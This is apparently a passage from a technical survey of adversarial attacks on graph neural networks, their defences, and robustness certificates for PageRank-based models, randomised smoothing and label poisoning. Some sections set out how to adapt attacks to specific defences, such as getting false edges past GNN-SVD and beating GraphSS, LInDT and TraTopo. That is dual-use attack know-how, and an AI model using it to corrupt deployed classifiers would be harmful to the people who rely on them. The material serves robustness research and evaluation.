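| Pro-GNN | Ignores the low-rank penalty while searching, trains several stand-in models with different random seeds, and starts from a successful attack on a GCN |
| GNNGuard | Keeps the gradient for edges below the similarity threshold |
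| GRAND | Uses one random copy per training round, fixes the random seed, and starts from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Measures each node's distance to all other nodes, so that missing edges also have a gradient |

GNN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break in a first version, and GNN-SVD about three days.

### Getting a false edge past GNN-SVD

Against GNN-SVD, Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that disappear when the defence keeps only the first terms of the singular value decomposition. Gradients are also of little help to an attacker, because tiny changes to the graph can make the decomposition's gradients change drastically.

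The adaptive attack avoids differentiating the decomposition. It takes the leading eigenvectors v_k of the clean adjacency matrix and computes, for each node i,

P_ii = Σ_k (v_k)_i²

P_ii measures how much of a change at node i the approximation preserves. The attack multiplies the benefit of changing the edge between nodes i and j by the weight W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2.

For example, suppose a survey paper has edges to nine other papers, which have no further edges. Elsewhere in the graph, the target has a single edge, to a related paper. GNN-SVD keeps two terms, and both describe the large group around the survey. P is 1 for the survey, 1/9 for each of its nine neighbours and 0 for the target. The attacker can add one edge:

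| False edge from the target to | Weight W | Strength of the false edge after filtering | Strength of the genuine edge after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| One of the nine papers | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

W only roughly predicts the final strength, but it ranks the two options correctly. The filter is meant to remove false edges, but it keeps the false edge to the survey at slightly more than full strength and almost removes the target's genuine edge, so the target depends mostly on the false one.

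The real attacks on GNN-SVD followed this pattern and linked nodes of very high degree. Compared with attacks on a GCN, they also changed the early terms of the decomposition more and the late terms less. Even some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN changed the early terms, which undermines the observation that led to GNN-SVD.

### Budgets and results

Mujkanovic and colleagues used versions of Cora-ML and Citeseer with 2,485 and 2,110 nodes, and repeated every experiment on five random splits. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15% of the edges. For attacks on single nodes, they picked 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six groups with degrees between 1 and 25. Each of these attacks could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. They ran evasion and poisoning attacks in both cases.

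They also tuned most defences, and the GCN, to withstand adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. A tuned defence can easily beat a GCN with default settings, so if only the defence is tuned, part of its apparent gain may come from the tuning.

Some researchers plotted accuracy against the number of edge changes so that their results would not depend on a single attack budget. For attacks on the whole graph, their robustness score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They measure the area only up to the point where the two lines cross, because beyond it a defender would get higher accuracy by ignoring the edges.

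Adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The transferred attacks were already stronger than usual for attacks on the whole graph, because the researchers ran several on the GCN and kept the best one for each budget.

Almost half the defences did worse than the tuned GCN under attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others made little difference. GNN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% under poisoning with a 2.5% budget and to 9% under evasion with a 5% budget. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their original papers reported. GRAND looked like a good choice for Citeseer but was weaker on Cora-ML, so a defence developed on one of these graphs may not help much on another.

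The comparison may still overstate the defences' advantage over the GCN. Every attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack could do more damage. Several research groups have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, so the limit for the GCN is probably closer to its true robustness than the limits for the seven defences are to theirs.

On the other hand, few real attackers know a model's weights, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks are relevant to practical security. A filter that stops Nettack may be useful against an attacker who has only Nettack. That is a much weaker claim than general robustness, and it fails once attackers learn which filter is in use.

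When attacks targeted a single node, the number of edge changes needed was usually proportional to the node's degree, so a budget equal to the degree succeeded on about the same share of nodes with one edge as with five. Attacks on the whole graph caused nodes of all degrees to be misclassified at similar rates. This doesn't support the common belief, which *Structack* also defends, that such attacks work best when they concentrate on low-degree nodes.

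The results exclude adversarial training because it needs a clean graph, and because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to simulate a series of attacks within each training run. The main experiments also use small graphs, because most of the defences can't handle large ones. In one test on the citation graph with 169,000 nodes, a version of GNN-Jaccard based on cosine similarity gained some robustness against a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive one.

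### A reusable set of attacked graphs

The team published the altered graphs from these experiments so that others could test new defences on them. Graphs made to defeat one defence often damage others, and those made against Pro-GNN transferred especially well. Even so, when the researchers tried every attack on every model, the attack designed for a given model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases.

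The set of graphs is therefore useful mainly for ruling defences out. A defence that loses its gains on any one of them is not robust, but passing on all of them is much weaker evidence of robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that GNN-SVD would partly pass if the set lacked the graphs made specifically against it.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GPROMPTSHIELD*, used graphs from the set to test "prompts" for GNNs. They train a network on clean graphs and then keep it fixed. To adapt it to a new task, they learn a prompt, a small set of numbers that they add to the node features. An attack on the new task's graph can corrupt this learning even though the network doesn't change.

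They propose two defences. One adds special prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few edges or with neighbours unlike themselves. The other trains a separate network on features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels. With five labels per class, they tested both on graphs made against GNN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GNN-Jaccard. These are the results with one of their two methods of pre-training:

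| Method | Range of accuracies over eight tests |
|---|---|
| GPPT, an existing prompt method | 20–47% |
| Special prompts for vulnerable nodes | 46–57% |
| Extra labels from features | 63–66% |

The extra labels probably help because false edges can't affect a network that sees only features. Song and colleagues describe their evaluation as a test under adaptive attacks, but the attacks were adapted to four other defences. An attack adapted to their own defence could, for example, give a victim enough similar-looking neighbours that it no longer counts as vulnerable.

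### What the large comparisons measure

The attackers in Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark plan their changes on a separate GCN, so the low success rates they achieve against GNNGuard measure transferred attacks. These rates don't contradict GNNGuard's poor performance against attackers who know about it.

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies how robustness depends on the patterns in the graph and on the type and size of the GNN, using four datasets and three attacks (Metattack, Nettack and random changes). The results can guide the design of new models, but they don't rank existing defences.

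### How to attack GraphSS, LInDT and TraTopo

GraphSS is among the 49 defences in the survey by Mujkanovic and colleagues, but not among the seven they attacked. The papers that introduced GraphSS, LInDT and TraTopo tested them with random changes or with attacks designed for ordinary GNNs. In their TraTopo paper, He and colleagues reran LInDT and got lower scores than the original paper reported, but Zhuang is an author of both papers, so this was not an independent replication.

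An adaptive attack on GraphSS would need to make the classifier confidently wrong. Suppose the label transition matrix for Cora's seven classes has 0.9 on the diagonal and divides the rest of each row equally. A noisy label that is correct then multiplies the odds of the true class over any other class by 0.9/0.0167, or 54. Many attacks stop once the wrong class is just ahead, and GraphSS can easily correct the prediction for such a node. The attacker should continue until the wrong class is more than 54 times as likely as the true one, which means a gap of about 4 between their scores, z. With the loss that Geisler and colleagues recommend, the attacker would maximise tanh(z_other − z_true − 4).

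If GraphSS instead takes its noisy labels from the attacked graph, the attack is easier, because a node whose prediction is barely wrong also gets that wrong class as its noisy label.

LInDT adds the neighbours' votes, so the attacker would also have to make a wrong class win the vote. The best false neighbours would be nodes that LInDT confidently and consistently assigns to one wrong class. Attacking several linked victims together could work better still, because each would spread the error to the others.

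TraTopo predicts links only for uncertain nodes with fewer than three edges. Besides steering it with a hub, an attacker could therefore make it skip a target node that has two edges by adding a third.

All three methods use repeated sampling or hard choices between labels, which gradients can't pass through. The attacker could replace these steps with average probabilities during the search. Trying every edge on the complete defence would be slow. Zhuang and Al Hasan measured 29 seconds per run for LInDT on Cora, so testing the roughly 2,700 possible changes at one target would take about 22 hours to choose one edge.

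### Certificates for classifiers based on PageRank

However many attacks a defence survives, a better one may exist. A certificate rules that out for a given node and budget.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificates for GNNs against changes to edges. The certificates cover models that score every node for each class, then average these scores using personalised PageRank weights. The paper's main example is a variant of PPNP, the model that APPNP approximates. The certificates also cover label propagation, which uses the known labels in place of a network's scores.

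Take a target's predicted class and one rival class. Let r_v be node v's own score for the predicted class minus its score for the rival. A random walker collects r_v at each node it visits and continues with probability β. The expected total from node v is

x_v = r_v + β × (average of x_j over the nodes j that v links to)

The target keeps its predicted class if x stays positive for every rival, even on the worst graph the attacker can make.

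Suppose a target has r = 0.2 and three neighbours with x = 1, and β is 0.85. Its total is 0.2 + 0.85 × 1, or 1.05. The attacker can add links to nodes with x = −2. One such link lowers the total to 0.41, two lower it to 0.03, and three lower it to −0.23. If these are the worst available nodes and the attacker can only add links at the target, the prediction is certified for two changes but not for three. The result depends on the target's degree:

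| Degree of the target | False links it can withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 |

In this example, a node withstands false links as long as they number less than 70% of its degree. Certified robustness therefore looks very different when the attack budget is fixed than when it grows with degree.

On a real graph, the attacker can also change the links of other nodes, which changes their values of x. The full method handles this in three steps:

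1. Compute x for every node on the current graph.
2. At each node, make the permitted link changes that lower its value most.
3. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

When the only constraint is a local budget, which limits the changes at each node, the method finds the worst graph exactly. One run for each pair of classes covers all the nodes, so Cora-ML needs at most 49 runs. The method also produces a real attack against any node that fails the test.

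A global budget makes the problem much harder because all the nodes share a limited number of changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They instead solve a simplified version that can underestimate robustness but never overestimate it, so a node that fails this test may still be safe.

### How the 2019 budgets affect the results

In experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer, Bojchevski and Günnemann certified many more nodes as robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. The PPNP variant was much more robust than label propagation, which uses no node features. Nodes were more robust if most of the nodes within two steps shared their class. Lowering β also improved robustness considerably because it reduces the influence of distant nodes, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5%.

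Training the model to have larger worst-case margins increased the share of certified nodes by around 13%. On Citeseer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training loss.

The shares of certified nodes depend heavily on the local budget, which was

b_v = max(d_v − 11 + s, 0)

where d_v is the degree and s sets the strength of the attack. With s at 6, nobody can change the links of a node with five or fewer, which includes most citation papers. With s at 10, a node with one link is still untouchable, while a node with thirty can have 29 changes. Low-degree nodes may therefore look safe because the rules protect them, and these results can't show that they are robust.

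The attacker also couldn't remove any edge of a spanning tree, a set of edges that keeps the graph connected. This version of Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, so such a tree could contain more than a third of the edges. This restriction makes removal attacks look weaker than they might be in practice. The method also treats links as one-way, whereas a false link in the usual citation graphs changes the neighbourhoods of both papers.

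### Randomised smoothing for sparse graphs

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any GNN. It makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies a node in each copy and takes the most common answer. A few changes to the original graph only slightly alter which copies are likely, so they can't overturn a large enough majority.

The difficulty is choosing how to randomize the data. Earlier methods gave every entry the same chance of flipping. In Cora-ML, flipping even 1% of the adjacency matrix's entries would give each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average degree of 6. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) solved this by using separate probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one. In one experiment, p₋ was 0.4 and p₊ was 0.00002, so only about one node in 18 would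 gain a random neighbour.

The calculation is simplest when p₊ is zero, so that the copies differ only in which edges are missing. Suppose p₋ is 0.6 and an attacker deletes two edges. Both edges were missing in 0.6², or 36%, of the original copies. The other 64% contained at least one of them, so those copies can't occur after the attack. Suppose the predicted class won 90% of the original votes. In the worst case, that included every vote from the 64%. That leaves 26 of the remaining 36 percentage points, or 72% of the votes, so the prediction is safe. If the class had won only 80% originally, it might keep just 16 of the 36, or 44%, and there would be no certificate.

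Added edges are harder to deal with. If the attacker adds two edges, both disappear in only 36% of the new copies. The certificate has to assume that all the other copies vote for the wrong class, so it can never guarantee a majority. These are the original votes needed for a certificate with p₊ at zero:

| Edges changed by the attacker | Deleted, p₋ = 0.6 | Added, p₋ = 0.6 | Deleted, p₋ = 0.8 | Added, p₋ = 0.8 |
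|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 82.0% | Impossible | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 89.2% | Impossible | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 96.1% | Impossible | 83.6% | Impossible |
| 10 | 99.7% | Impossible | 94.6% | Impossible |

Raising p₋ strengthens the certificates, but the GNN then has to classify copies with very few edges. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell as the random changes to the graph increased. Sparse graphs are at a disadvantage because their nodes have few edges. With p₋ at 0.8, a node with three edges loses all of them in about half the copies.

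The stronger guarantee against deletions also applies when an attacker has already added edges. If the attacker added five edges, the clean graph is the observed graph with those five deleted. A certificate for five deletions from the observed graph therefore covers the clean graph, so the classifier's prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. This holds only if the attack has not affected training.

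### Certified results and their limits

Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the votes from a million random copies, which took about half a second per node on Cora-ML. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. For a GCN, using separate flip probabilities raised the average certified number of feature deletions from 2.03 with equal probabilities to 9.99 with p₋ at 0.6 and p₊ at 0.01.

Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. The team attributed this to most nodes having few neighbours, so that a few links to another class can easily change the prediction. APPNP withstood edge changes better than a GCN, but the team concluded that none of the models was really robust.

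They also compared their method with the 2019 certificates on 50 nodes of Cora-ML, and it certified significantly more nodes against deletions. The comparison is imperfect because smoothing certifies the majority vote over random copies, while the older method certifies the original classifier. They left out additions because the older method took more than 12 hours with a global budget.

A missing smoothing certificate is weak evidence of vulnerability. The calculation uses only the votes and assumes the worst case for how the GNN produced them, so a node without a certificate may still withstand every attack. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) likewise notes that robustness is unknown for budgets that a certificate doesn't cover.

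That paper also addresses a problem with adding up certificates for separate nodes. The worst graph for one node may be harmless to another, but an attacker has to choose a single graph for all of them. If 40 of 100 nodes lack certificates, a single attack may still be unable to mislead all 40. Collective certificates are computed for all the nodes together and can guarantee a higher accuracy for the whole set.

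A robustness certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct. Bojchevski and Günnemann certify whichever class the model predicts, so a wrong prediction can be certified. They separately report certifiable accuracy, which counts only nodes that are both certified and correctly classified. A network that ignores edges would be certified against any edge changes at every node, including those it misclassifies. If enough false edges would change a node's true class, as when someone takes over an account, a certificate covering that many changes guarantees that the model will keep predicting the old class when it should change its prediction.

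### Certificates against poisoned training data

The certificates above apply to a model that has already been trained. Robustness to poisoning is harder to certify because each change to the training data can lead to different weights. Earlier work on label poisoning found that one well-chosen wrong label could cut a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues cite that result in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), which introduced the first certificates for GNNs against wrong training labels. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, to work out how changed labels would affect the trained network without retraining it for every combination of labels. The certificates are exact, so they also identify the predictions that an attacker could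 change, and a collective version covers the whole test set. But the certificates are for sufficiently wide networks, and the guarantee for an ordinary GNN depends on how closely it behaves like one.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) deals with poisoned data more generally, including backdoors, where an attacker trains a hidden trigger into the model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives exact certificates for groups of models that each train on a separate part of the data and then vote. Gosch, Chen and colleagues' 2026 method for graphs also uses such a vote and covers poisoned edges as well as poisoned labels.
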